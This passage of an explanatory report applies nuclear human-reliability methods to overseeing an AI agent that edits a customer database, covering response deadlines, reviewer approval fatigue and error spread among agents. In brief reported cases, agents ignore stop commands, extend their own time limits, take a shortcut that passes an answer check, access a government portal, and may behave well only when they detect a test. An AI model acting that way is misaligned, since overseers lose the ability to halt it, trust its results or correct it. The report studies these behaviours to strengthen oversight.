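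Giving full marks for failing every time makes sense because the two agents need different tests. If an agent always fails on the same tasks, the company can find those tasks by testing it on many different ones, and then keep the agent away from them. Repeating a task adds little. If the agent fails at random, one success on a task proves little, so the company has to repeat tasks as well. *Looking Forward* (Xing and Lin, 2025) lists several possible causes of such variation, including randomness in how models generate text, search tools that return different results, and vague instructions.

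Rabanser and colleagues found that overall reliability had improved only a little over 24 months, while accuracy had risen steadily. Models that could solve a task often solved it on some attempts and failed on others. Most models coped well with broken tools, but some did noticeably worse when a person reworded a request. Newer models were better at estimating how often they would succeed overall, but on the general-assistant tasks they were not much better at telling which answers were wrong, so the company can't rely on the agent to flag its own destructive errors.

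The safety results are more encouraging. On the airline tasks, the newest models broke far fewer rules than older ones, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. But another language model judged the violations, and it can make mistakes too. The test was also small. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the benchmark's 50 tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest, and five runs of each task gave 130 trials. Even if a model had no serious violations in these trials, the upper bound on its rate of serious violations would be 2.3% per run, or about 11% if all five runs of a task tend to go the same way.

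Another widely cited measure is the time horizon used by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an agent is expected to succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the length at which it is expected to succeed four times out of five. The gap between them shows how much shorter tasks must be to cut the failure rate from one in two to one in five.

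If an agent had a constant chance of failing per minute of work, the formula for independent steps would make its 50% horizon about three times its 80% horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, gave OpenAI's o3 a 50% horizon of around 110 minutes, though newer models have since overtaken it. A constant failure rate would then imply an 80% horizon of about 35 minutes, a 99% horizon of under two minutes and a 99.9% horizon of about ten seconds. These shorter horizons are illustrations, not METR's measurements, but they show that an assessor who hopes to keep errors below one in a thousand can learn little from a 50% or 80% horizon.

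Real agents don't follow such a neat curve. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. He found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for the systems than tasks that take two minutes, but beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR ran each model only about eight times on each task, and eight successes out of eight are still consistent with a failure rate of 31% on that task.

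In newer work from METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". For the database, horizons of any kind have a more basic problem, which is that they measure whether an agent completes a task rather than whether it does damage. An agent may fail a task by giving up halfway and do no damage, or complete it and delete a customer's record along the way.

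### From the test to the real database

Even the company's own 1,000 trials measure the agent under test conditions. Its error rate in use may differ, partly because the tasks may be different. Tests need answers that somebody can mark as right or wrong, so they tend to leave out messy cases. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this biases benchmarks towards clear-cut work. He cites OpenAI's internal data, in which the length of real tasks that AI could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations from benchmarks had predicted. Naam is a commentator arguing a case, and task length is not an error rate, but his point about marking applies to the database too. Staff can easily write a test with two obvious duplicates, but it is much harder to write one about a father and son who share a name, an address and a phone number.

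The choice of tasks can affect the result even for the same model. When METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a new set of tasks and new testing software, every estimate changed, though most stayed within the earlier margins of error. The company can reduce this problem by testing the agent on real requests, in its staff's original wording, using a recent copy of the database.

The company also needs new trials after any change to the model version, instructions or tools, although a small change may need only a few trials of whatever it could affect. If the supplier updates the model without telling customers, the company may not know that its evidence is out of date, so it should ask for a fixed version or at least for notice of changes.

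The agent may also behave differently if it recognises a test, which would be easy if the test database contained customers with names like "Test User 1". Realistic data helps, as does a trial period in which the agent works on live requests but staff approve each change before it takes effect. Neither can rule the problem out, since an agent may behave well because it has noticed the approval step. Running more trials doesn't help, because an agent that is careful only during tests could pass 300,000 of them. When assessors cannot rule out deliberate misbehaviour, some assume that it occurs rather than estimate a rate.

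In the register, the assessor can enter 0.3% per change as the conservative value for ordinary mistakes and 0.05% as the best estimate. The evidence is 1,000 trials without a mistake, and the entry should include the model version tested, the length of the sessions and the number of trials that involved bulk changes. If the trials were easier than the real work, the assessor may want to add a margin to the 0.3%. That margin needs its own line in the register, or a later reader may add a second one for the same reason.

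## Choosing how late the human response is

The on-call engineer can recover a deleted record before the database's 30-minute hold runs out only if the time required is shorter than the time available. The time available runs from the first sign of trouble until intervention can no longer prevent the loss. The time required includes noticing the problem, understanding it, deciding what to do, acting, and waiting for the action to take effect.

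Reactor analysts may need to simulate a plant to find the time available. In *Estimation of Operator Action Time Windows by RELAP5/MOD3.3*, Prošek, Mavko and Čepin (2009) simulated three kinds of accident to find the latest moment at which operators could act and still prevent damage to the core. For the database, a setting determines the time available. The first sign of trouble is the deletion itself, which the database logs at once, so the engineer has the full 30 minutes. For some actions, the time available is zero. If the agent emails the customer list to a stranger, nobody can get it back, so the engineer gets no credit however fast she responds.

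### Adding up the time required

In IDHEAS-ECA, one of its methods for analysing human error, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) divides a response into detection, understanding, decision-making, action and coordination between teams. For an agent, it helps to separate the moment when a monitor spots the trouble from the moment when a person notices the alarm, and to add the wait for the action to work. The company has not run any drills yet, so the figures in this table are guesses:

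| Part of the response | What happens in the example | Best estimate | Conservative value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The monitor finds the deletion and pages the engineer | 1 minute | 5 minutes |
| Notice | She hears the page and opens her laptop | 3 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Understanding | She works out what the agent has done | 3 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Decision | She decides to halt it | 1 minute | 5 minutes |
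| Action | She cuts off its access and starts the recovery | 1 minute | 5 minutes |
| Effect | The agent stops and the record returns | 1 minute | 5 minutes |
| Total | | 10 minutes | 50 minutes |

She has 20 minutes to spare on the best estimates but is 20 minutes late on the conservative values. The six conservative values would seldom occur together if they were independent, but they might at three in the morning, because someone who has just woken up is slow at everything.

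**Detection** can take a long time because an agent's mistakes often look like normal work. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study for the research institute Data & Society, describes a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on its own routine tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off, by calculating an average for each fly and then for the group. The agent instead used a single fly to represent the group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted range and would not have set off an alarm that checked the answer. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they went through the agent's steps.

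Outside a laboratory, the delay can last weeks. OpenAI's agents accessed a portal of Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, on 18 June 2026. OpenAI knew about it in August, and the government learned of it on 10 September, twelve weeks after the access. If detection takes that long, it makes no difference whether an engineer responds to an alert in three minutes or fifteen.

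**Notice** depends on how many alarms are false. Suppose three customers a day close their accounts within a month of logging in, and the monitor pages the engineer each time. If the agent makes a destructive error once every ten days, she gets about thirty false alarms for each real one and may stop getting out of bed for the alarms.

**Understanding** takes longer when the agent has done a lot. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents worked out which two US presidents were born farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages and produced a log of 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, reading it once would take half an hour, which is all the time the database engineer has. If she follows an agent live, its plan may change before she finishes reading it.

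**Decision** is slow if the engineer needs a manager's permission, or if she fears that halting the agent mid-job will leave the database in a mess. Nuclear plants deal with a similar problem during fires. *Demonstrating the Feasibility And Reliability Of Operator Manual Actions*, a 2006 draft guide from the NRC, distinguishes reactive actions, which operators take after diagnosing a change in the plant, from preventive actions, which they take as soon as they have detected and located a fire, without further diagnosis. The company could likewise tell its engineer to cut off the agent's access after any alarm and investigate afterwards. That would remove most of the understanding and decision time before the halt, though she would still have to find the right records to recover.

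**Action** fails if stopping the agent depends on its cooperation. A researcher at Meta sent stop commands to an agent that was working on her email, but it carried on. Automatic limits can fail in the same way. Passi and Singh describe a test in which the company Sakana AI set time limits on experiments run by its system for automating research. When experiments ran over the limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

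**Effect** includes repairing the damage as well as halting the agent. An outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) that press reports linked to an AI coding agent lasted 13 hours. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls, not the AI. That dispute matters when an assessor lists initiating events. When estimating the time required, the assessor should note how long an outage can last and not assume that service returns as soon as someone halts the agent.

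A total that fits within the time available may only show that the response is possible. The NRC calls an action feasible if people can complete it in the available time, and reliable if different crews can do so repeatedly under varying conditions. A crew that succeeds once in three attempts has shown only that the action is feasible. The engineer needs to show that her response is reliable before an assessor gives her much credit for it.

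### Giving operators no credit for the first 30 minutes

Nuclear regulators use rules as well as estimates like those in the table. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) tells its inspectors in *Early initiation of safety systems* (NS-TAST-GD-010, 2024) that a safety system should need no human help for about 30 minutes after it starts. If a fault develops faster than that, the system should start automatically.

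ONR starts the clock when the operators receive the alarm, whereas the association of western European nuclear regulators starts it at the initiating event. The calculation then has two steps:

earliest credited action = alarm + 30 minutes, or + the time to detect, diagnose and plan if that is longer

completion = earliest credited action + the time to carry it out

The human response must be complete before it is too late for the safety system to start and bring the plant to a safe state. Analysts should also check whether a small delay could make the outcome much worse.

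ONR justifies the 30 minutes on the grounds that people are most likely to make mistakes immediately after something goes wrong, when they are under stress, face many alarms and don't yet understand the situation. It did not derive the figure from measurements of how long operators take. The rule also pushes designers to build safety systems that can work without operators for a while, for example with enough cooling water that nobody has to start a pump early on.

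Operators may still act sooner, either by starting a safety system before it starts itself or by trying to repair one that has failed. But the design should prevent them from switching off a system that is responding correctly. In the database example, an employee in a hurry should not be able to turn off the checker for blocking a job.

ONR accepts exceptions if the plant's owner can justify them. An existing plant may rely on earlier human action if automation is not reasonably practicable, but its owner must show that the alarms are unambiguous, the actions are simple, the staff practise them and there is time to spare. Owners of simpler facilities may argue that they don't need the full 30 minutes. ONR gives the example of a crane driver, who is already at the controls, can see what has gone wrong and always responds by stopping. The rule also doesn't apply to severe accidents or to probabilistic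 analyses, for which ONR wants best estimates.

The database engineer is in a much weaker position than the crane driver, because she may be asleep and stopping the agent doesn't bring back the record. Under ONR's rule, the assessment can credit her actions only from 30 minutes after the page. The database has already erased the record by then, so she gets no credit.

The company can change this by holding deleted records for longer. If detection takes up to 5 minutes, and action and effect together take up to 10, the engineer needs a hold of at least 45 minutes. A two-hour hold would leave a margin of 75 minutes and would probably be easier to arrange than a faster response from her. The company could also give her a single control that cuts off the agent and stops the database from erasing anything. Her task would then be closer to the crane driver's, at least while she is awake and at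 her desk.

The IAEA gives 60 minutes as an example for actions in the plant but outside the control room, but ONR has no fixed 60-minute rule. When the control room directs such an action, analysts allow at least 30 minutes for diagnosis there and then add the time for communication, travel and the work itself. An assessment of an AI agent needs to add travel time in the same way if an engineer has to drive to the office to reach the backup storage.

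### Different times for different events

The American Nuclear Society (ANS) takes another approach in its standard ANSI/ANS-58.8. The first of the three editions, *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984), helped designers decide whether an operator could take an action or an automatic system had to. According to *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions*, a General Electric conference paper, the response times in the standard included conservative margins, and the ANS working group later checked them against newer industry data.

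In the second edition, ANS's *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994), the society set times that a design must allow before analysts can credit an operator. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *A Study of Time Response for Safety-Related Operator Actions*, report that these depend on how common the event is, and on n, the number of separate manipulations the operator has to make:

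| Type of event | Frequency per reactor per year | Minutes to diagnose | Minutes to act | Total for one manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately frequent | At least 1 in 10 | 5 | 1 + n | 7 minutes |
| Infrequent | Between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 | 10 | 3 + n | 14 minutes |
| Limiting fault | Between 1 in a million and 1 in 100 | 20 | 5 + n | 26 minutes |

The times come from measurements in simulators and are meant to cover 95% of responses. They are minimum allowances for the design and, according to the catalogue entry at GlobalSpec, should not be used as actual action times in procedures or training. The 1994 edition also has a section on exceptions, which covers the use of performance data and the effect of the criteria on plant safety. The current edition, ANS's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), sets out how to identify, calculate, validate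 and track the time limits for manual actions. ANS reaffirmed it in October 2024.

Lee and colleagues, who work for the Korean engineering company KEPCO E&C, object to assuming 30 minutes for every event. Their example is a break in the letdown line, a pipe that carries coolant out of the reactor's main circuit. Korean analysts classed this as a moderately frequent event and assumed that operators would not act for 30 minutes. The American plant on which the Korean reactors were modelled classed the same break as infrequent, and the NRC accepted the assumption that operators there would act after 10 minutes. Under the standard, the delay would be 7 or 14 minutes, depending on the class. Assuming 30 minutes makes the calculated consequences worse and the calculated safety margin smaller.

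Their argument has some force, because a familiar fault with one obvious remedy needs less time than a rare and confusing one. But a company that designs reactors benefits from larger calculated margins, and Lee and colleagues say that somebody must verify whether the American times suit Korean plants. Giving each event its own response time also meant that analysts could defend 7, 10, 14 or 30 minutes for the same break, and the people who chose the number often had an interest in the result.

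Using a fixed number can also discourage analysts from looking at the actual timing. Kim and Oh (2017), in *Operator Response Time Analysis Method for Important Human Actions*, write that many analyses assume operators act 30 minutes after the event starts, without working out when the alarm sounds or when action would be too late. They describe a leak in a steam generator, where rising water triggers the alarm. Analysts conservatively assume that the water is already just below the alarm level, so the alarm sounds almost at once. In reality it may sound much later, which would leave the operators only a few minutes before the assumed action. An assumption meant to be conservative about the plant can therefore overstate how much time the operators have.

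The fixed rule is a sensible starting point for an agent, because the company has no equivalent of the simulator data behind the American times and can't yet sort its agent's errors into familiar and unfamiliar ones. The rule's main drawback is that it gives the company no reason to respond faster. If an engineer cuts her response time from 25 minutes to 5, the assessment doesn't change, because it still assumes that nobody acts for the first 30 minutes.

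### From a deadline to a probability

Human reliability analysis, the branch of engineering that estimates how often people fail at a task, gives partial credit instead. Suppose drills show that the engineer's median response time, from deletion to recovery, is 10 minutes. Response times can't be negative but can be very long, so the assessor uses a lognormal distribution, in which the natural logarithm of the time follows a bell curve. If that logarithm has a standard deviation of 1, about two thirds of her responses take between 3.7 and 27 minutes, which is the median divided and multiplied by e (about 2.7).

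probability of missing the window = 1 − Φ((ln 30 − ln 10) / 1) = 1 − Φ(1.10) ≈ 13.6%

Here Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. The engineer misses the window about one time in seven, whereas under the 30-minute rule the assessor assumes that she always misses it. Replacing the rule with this distribution therefore cuts the estimated losses by a factor of seven, so the assessor needs to be sure of the distribution:

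| Median response | Standard deviation of the logarithm | Window | Chance of missing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.5 | 30 minutes | 1.4% |
| 10 minutes | 1 | 30 minutes | 13.6% |
| 10 minutes | 1.5 | 30 minutes | 23% |
| 20 minutes | 1 | 30 minutes | 34% |
| 10 minutes | 1 | 25 minutes | 18% |
| 10 minutes | 1 | 2 hours | 0.6% |

The first three rows have the same median, but the chance of a miss varies by a factor of more than sixteen. A company that reports only its typical response time therefore leaves out the most important number. The 25-minute row accounts for the delay before the page, which is easy to overlook. If the drills time the engineer from the page, and the monitor takes five minutes to page her, she has 25 minutes to respond, not 30.

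The last row is probably too optimistic. Under a lognormal distribution, she always responds eventually, but in practice her phone may be dead or she may be on a plane. If she is unreachable one time in fifty, the chance of a miss can't fall below 2%, however long the company holds the records. A handful of daytime drills wouldn't show how often she is unreachable or how slowly she responds at night.

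She can also respond in time and do the wrong thing, for example by restoring the wrong records. SPAR-H, a method that the NRC published in 2005, has base rates for such failures. They are 0.01 for a diagnosis and 0.001 for an action. Analysts multiply them by factors for stress, complexity, training and other conditions, including time. For diagnosis, the time factors work like this:

| Time for diagnosis | Multiplier | Diagnosis fails | Diagnosis or action fails |
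|---|---|---|---|
| Too little | None, since failure is certain | 1 | 1 |
| Barely enough, about two thirds of the normal time | 10 | 0.1 | 0.101 |
| Normal | 1 | 0.01 | 0.011 |
| Extra, up to twice the normal time and over 30 minutes | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Ample, over twice the normal time and over 30 minutes | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0011 |

The last column adds the base rate for an action, assuming normal conditions. With a 30-minute hold, the engineer can't qualify for either of the last two rows.

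If the engineer has a normal amount of time whenever she responds within the window, her total chance of failure is 0.136 + 0.864 × 0.011, or about 14.5%. Nearly all of that comes from responding late, so the company should spend money on the alarm and the hold before better instructions for restoring records. However, SPAR-H's rates were meant for trained crews in nuclear plants, and an engineer who has restored a database only twice may do considerably worse.

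### When somebody approves every change

The company could avoid the deadline by making the agent wait for a person's approval before each change. The reviewer can then take as long as they like, but may no longer be paying attention.

Reviewing 200 changes a day at 15 seconds each takes 50 minutes. At the best-estimate error rate of 0.05%, the reviewer sees one destructive error in 2,000 changes, or one every ten days on average. Someone who approved everything without reading it would be right 99.95% of the time. A careful reviewer of a good agent would also approve nearly everything, so a high approval rate can't show whether the reviewer is careful. Very short review times are more suspicious, but a quick reviewer may know the work well.

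This is approval fatigue, and it gets worse as agents improve. Passi and Singh argue that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people grow complacent and its failures are harder to notice. Their fieldwork supports the claim that failures are harder to notice, since the fruit-fly result looked right. However, they studied researchers who examined agents' work afterwards, and did not measure how attention declines over a day of approvals.

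A better measure is the share of wrong changes that the reviewer stops. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2025), the report of a seminar with experts from computing, psychology and law, suggests judging oversight partly by whether people detect wrong outputs and override them. The company can measure this by planting wrong changes in the queue, with a safeguard that keeps them out of the database. If the reviewer catches all of 30 planted changes, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 10% on her miss rate. The planted changes have to be plausible, and she must not be able to tell when she is being tested.

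The company can also ask for fewer approvals by requiring them only for dangerous changes, such as deletions and merges. If only five of the day's 200 changes are of this kind, the reviewer can use the same 50 minutes to spend ten minutes on each, which is long enough to look up the customer in the billing system. The company then relies on its list of dangerous changes being complete, so the list may also need to include edits that mark an account as closed.

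Managers who don't trust one reviewer often add a second. If each misses one wrong change in a hundred and they fail independently, both miss it only once in 10,000. But the second reviewer may see that a colleague has already approved the change, read the same explanation from the agent and look no further. THERP, a method of human reliability analysis from 1983, has formulas for this. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, set them out. If k is the second person's failure rate when working independently, the rate after the first person has failed is:

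| Dependence | Formula | Second reviewer fails if k = 0.01 | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Low | (1 + 19k) / 20 | 0.06 | 0.0006 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k) / 7 | 0.15 | 0.0015 |
| High | (1 + k) / 2 | 0.505 | 0.005 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

Under high dependence, the second reviewer misses about half of what the first one missed, so adding her only roughly halves the failure rate, though the managers may have expected it to fall a hundredfold.

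The precise numbers deserve little trust. Yang and Park explain that THERP's developers documented no technical basis for the degrees of dependence, which are 5%, 14.3% and 50% for the three middle levels. The handbook recommended revising them when data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for over forty years. Yang and Park tried to estimate the values from trials in which student operators started up a simulated reactor. Their estimates for eight pairs of actions ranged from 20% to 100%, but each rests on only one or two trials in which both actions failed. The paired actions were also successive steps by one operator, whereas the company has two people reviewing the same change.

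If the company has no data of its own, it should assume high dependence between two reviewers when the second sees the first one's decision. It can justify assuming a lower level if it hides that decision and the agent's explanation from the second reviewer and has them check the change against the billing system.

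## Choosing the order in which failures spread

If both reviewers approve a wrong deletion, the company can still restore the record from a backup, provided the backup is intact at that moment. The agent could damage the backups if its login still opens the folder that holds them. If it deletes the records of 500 prepaid customers at 14:00 and damages the backups at 16:00 while clearing disk space, staff have two hours to restore the records. If the same failures happen in the reverse order, staff can't use the backups at all, and the company gets the records back only if the engineer recovers them within 30 minutes.

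Counting failures alone doesn't distinguish the two cases. Because the agent can reach the backups, the assessor has to assume the worse order and can't count the backups as reducing the risk.

One failure can also make the next more likely, which turns a sequence into a cascade. For example, false alarms make the engineer slower to answer a real one. In *Incremental Risk Assessment for Cascading Failures in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Systems*, Liu, Pandey and colleagues (2026) calculate this effect for machines such as robots that try to agree on a meeting time. Whenever one machine drifts too far from the group, the researchers update the risk that each of the others will do the same. Their formulas require the noise and delays to be known, and nobody knows them for agents built on language models. But an assessor can still ask how each failure in a sequence changes the chance of the next.

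### Finding the unfavourable orders

Four events can happen in 24 orders, and ten events in more than 3.6 million, so an assessor can't examine every order. A more practical method is to try a few unfavourable patterns and discard any that cannot happen.

In one pattern, the protections fail before the agent makes its mistake. If the company tests its backup on the first of each month and the backup breaks on the tenth, nobody notices for three weeks.

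Another pattern is that everything fails at once, at the worst moment. For example, the agent deletes a record just before the nightly backup, while the checker is restarting after an update and nobody can reach the engineer. A shared cause can make such coincidences more common than they would be by chance.

In a third pattern, the failure reaches the best-connected component first. If the sales, billing and marketing agents all read the customer table, a wrong "closed" label there reaches all three, whereas a wrong label in the marketing agent's mailing list may go no further. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *From Spark to Fire*, using two systems where a central agent assigns work to the others. The infection rate was 100% in both systems when they planted an error in the central agent, but 15.9% in one system and 9.7% in the other when they planted it in one of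 the other agents.

A failure that starts in the best-connected component isn't always the worst case, because people may notice an error sooner if it reaches the whole system. The assessor should therefore also consider a failure that starts at the edge of the system, where nobody is checking for errors.

Finally, the assessor discards the orders that are physically impossible. If the agent's login no longer opens the backup folder, the agent cannot damage the backups first. If it deletes a record at one in the morning, the midnight backup still contains it. Orders that are merely unlikely stay on the list, and so does the case in which a faulty disk has ruined the backup, since that doesn't depend on the agent's permissions. The assessor should record the reason for each discarded order in the register.

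### A model of how errors spread between agents

These patterns work well for a few protections. When many agents exchange messages, the assessor also needs to estimate roughly how far an error will spread. Earlier tests showed that one agent's errors can cluster, and other agents may then adopt them.

Xie and colleagues model this much as epidemiologists model an infection. Suppose the company has four agents, for sales, billing, marketing and the database, and each reads the messages of the other three. The sales agent wrongly concludes that customers with no orders this year have left. The model needs two numbers:

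- The adoption probability, β, is the chance per round that an agent takes up the error from one colleague who has it.
- The recovery rate, δ, is the chance per round that an agent drops the error, whether because it corrects itself, forgets, or meets an outside check.

Let s be the probability that an agent currently holds the error. The chance that one particular colleague passes it on is β times that colleague's s. Multiplying together the chances that each colleague fails to pass it on gives the chance that none of them does, and one minus that product is the chance that at least one succeeds. Only an agent that doesn't already hold the error can newly adopt it. Adding the agents that held it and kept it gives the update rule:

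s in the next round = (1 − δ) × s + (1 − s) × [1 − product of (1 − β × s of each colleague the agent reads)]

As an invented example, suppose β is 0.2 and δ is 0.3, and only the sales agent holds the error at the start. After one round, the sales agent has a 70% chance of still holding it, and each of the other three agents has a 20% chance of having adopted it, so the expected number of agents with the error rises from 1 to 1.3. After two rounds, the expected number is about 1.4. It eventually levels off at about 1.8 of the four agents, when new adoptions balance recoveries.

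While few agents hold the error, a simpler calculation is enough:

growth factor per round ≈ 1 − δ + β × spectral radius

If every agent in a network forwards each message it receives to all its readers, the spectral radius is the factor by which the number of copies grows per round in the long run. In the network of four agents, every copy turns into three, so the radius is 3. In a star, where a central agent exchanges messages with four workers, one copy at the centre becomes four, and each worker then sends one back. The number of copies quadruples every two rounds, so the radius is 2.

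An error grows at first if the growth factor is above 1, which means that:

β × spectral radius > δ

In the example, 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, which is more than 0.3, and the growth factor is 1.3. The company could stop the growth by lowering the adoption probability below 0.1 or raising the recovery rate above 0.6. It could also have each agent read only one other, which would reduce the radius to 1. If it instead expanded to ten fully connected agents, the radius would be 9, and the same error would initially grow by a factor of 2.5 per round.

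The model treats each colleague's message as an independent attempt. If three colleagues repeat the same sentence, this may overstate the spread because the third repetition may add little, or understate it because the agent may take the matching messages as confirmation.

### What the spread experiments measured

To fit the model, Xie and colleagues gave one of five agents a random codeword and watched it spread for five rounds. They ran 20 trials for each arrangement of the agents. The table adds the spectral radius, which follows from the arrangement:

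| Arrangement | Spectral radius | Adoption probability | Recovery rate | Final share of agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Chain with some links back | 0 to 1.7, depending on the links | 0.85 | 0.02 | 82% |
| Fully connected | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

The fully connected agents have the lowest adoption probability, but each can adopt the codeword from any of four colleagues. If all four have it, the chance of adopting it in one round is 1 − 0.63^4, or 84%.

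The one-way chain shows a weakness in the growth condition. Its spectral radius is zero because the last agent has no one to pass a message to. The adoption probability times the radius is therefore also zero, which is below any recovery rate, so the condition predicts no growth. Yet the codeword reached 92% of the agents. The condition describes whether an error can keep multiplying by circulating through the network. An error can't circulate in a chain, but it can still pass through every agent once. If each of the four links has only one chance to pass an error on and does so 92% of the time, the error reaches the last agent 72% of the time.

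Using the condition to declare a chain safe would therefore be a serious mistake. It is better to multiply the probabilities along the chain's links instead. Xie and colleagues describe their risk indicator as a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor.

The fitted values also call for some caution. An agent counted as having adopted the codeword if its output contained the exact string, so the test measured copying. The codeword had no meaning, and agents had no reason to reject it. The curves fit closely, but each has two fitted parameters and only four data points.

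Their second experiment used a more realistic error. They built groups of three or four agents with six software frameworks, and some groups included a reviewer to check the work. In each group, one agent's instructions contained a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source. This time, an agent counted as having adopted the error if its output included or relied on the notice without explicitly rejecting it. By the end, every agent had adopted the error in five of the frameworks, and an average of 89.2% had done so in the sixth, LangChain.

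That starting condition is unfavourable because developers train agents to follow their instructions, so an error placed in those instructions is probably more likely to spread than one an agent introduces while working. This is reasonable for a worst case, but an assessor shouldn't quote the 100% as the rate at which ordinary mistakes spread.

### Errors that weaken along the way

Another experiment had nearly the opposite result. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had chains of two or three language models answer questions on ten topics, from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire. Each model saw the question and all earlier answers before writing its own. The researchers split the answers into individual claims and scored each from 0 to 1, with higher scores for claims the facts supported less. Across 250 chains of three models, the average score fell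 from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last. In chains of two, it fell from 0.413 to 0.345.

They also followed individual claims from one model to the next. The later model corrected 35% of them and made another 19% less wrong. It left 21% as false as before, made 7% worse and deleted 11%. In 4% of cases, it spoiled or removed a correct claim. This helps explain why factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769 in the chains of three.

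Part of the improvement may have come from having a more careful model write the last answer. Each model's average score matches the average for one position in the chain, which implies that GPT-5.3 always went first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third. A further test with the models in different orders helps to separate this effect from the rest of the improvement. When GPT-5.3 went last, the final score was 0.326 or 0.338, compared with 0.417 when a single model answered alone. If GPT-5.3 is a fair comparison for that single model, a little over half of the original improvement remains after the change of order.

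The two sets of results are compatible because Xie and colleagues followed one planted error, while Jamshidi and colleagues averaged over all the claims in an answer. An answer can therefore improve on average and still pass on an important false claim.

The agents' jobs also differed between the chains and the frameworks. In the chains of Jamshidi and colleagues, every model answered the same question about public knowledge, so a later model could recognise a mistake from what it had learned in training. In the frameworks, each agent built on the previous agent's work, as a programmer builds on an architect's plan, and had less reason to question it.

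The database agents are more like the second group. Nothing in a model's training shows whether a particular customer has left. Unless the agents check the billing system, an assessor should assume that each agent will accept a wrong "closed" label and pass it on. If they do check, the company can measure how often the check catches a planted error and use that figure instead.

### Predicting the spread from local measurements

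Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) propose a way to make such measurements in *From Local Errors to System Failures*. They run a group of agents twice on the same question, once normally and once with an error inserted, and score how much each agent's input and output change. They use many such pairs of runs to estimate how strongly each agent responds to errors in what it reads. They then multiply these estimates along each path from the inserted error to the final answer and add up the products.

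In a simplified version for the database, suppose the marketing agent passes on 80% of a change in the sales agent's message, and the database agent responds to 50% of a change in the marketing agent's message. That path contributes 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If the database agent also reads the sales agent's message directly and responds to 10% of the change, the two paths add up to 0.5. The number of paths is finite because each job ends after a finite number of steps. The method therefore works for a one-way chain, where the spectral radius is not useful.

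Yu and colleagues tested this on six arrangements of agents, using three Qwen models. They compared the predicted and measured responses by rank correlation, which is 1 if the cases are in the same order in both and around 0 if the orders are unrelated. Their method averaged 0.84, while a simpler method that related the inserted error directly to the final answer, ignoring the agents in between, averaged 0.47.

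The method was much less helpful for predicting the size of the response. Its average error was between 0.22 and 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, only slightly better than the simpler method's 0.25 to 0.26. In a test on ten topics, it ranked the responses well for DNA and photosynthesis, with correlations of 0.93 and 0.82, but the average error in size was 0.02 for DNA and 0.39 for photosynthesis. An assessor could use the method to decide which arrangement of agents is more vulnerable, but shouldn't use its output as a probability of failure in a calculation. Yu and colleagues also disclose that the model scoring the changes received some information about the inserted errors, with instructions to ignore it.

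The experiments also show that the damage depends on where an error enters. When every agent that read the shared input received the same factual error, the accuracy of the final answers fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model. When only one agent received it, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points. An error that enters through one agent can therefore do little damage to the final answer, even though planted errors spread widely in the frameworks. This is a good reason to start the unfavourable sequence for the database in the customer table rather than in one agent's messages.

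### The race between spread and intervention

How much damage a spreading error does also depends on when somebody stops it. Suppose the company has grown to 40 agents, each of which reads three others and has three readers. The spectral radius is again 3, and with the earlier values for adoption and recovery, the number of agents with the error grows by up to 30% per round. A round takes five minutes. In each round, every agent that holds the error deletes one customer who hasn't left. If one agent starts with the error and the engineer halts all 40 after k rounds, then:

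expected wrong deletions ≤ 1 + 1.3 + 1.3^2 + … + 1.3^(k − 1) = (1.3^k − 1) / 0.3

The table uses the engineer's best-estimate response time of 10 minutes, the 30 minutes of the nuclear rule and her conservative total of 50 minutes:

| Time until the halt | Agents with the error | Wrong deletions | Wrong deletions if adoption is 0.1 | Wrong deletions if the error can't spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
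| 10 minutes | 1.7 | 2.3 | 2 | 1.7 |
| 30 minutes | 4.8 | 13 | 6 | 2.9 |
| 50 minutes | 14 | 43 | 10 | 3.2 |

A response that takes five times as long roughly doubles the number of wrong deletions if the error can't spread, and raises it more than eighteenfold if it can. So a conservative response time matters far more for a group of agents than for one. The figures are upper limits, because growth slows as fewer agents remain to adopt the error. After 75 minutes, for example, the formula would give 51 agents with the error, although the company has only 40.

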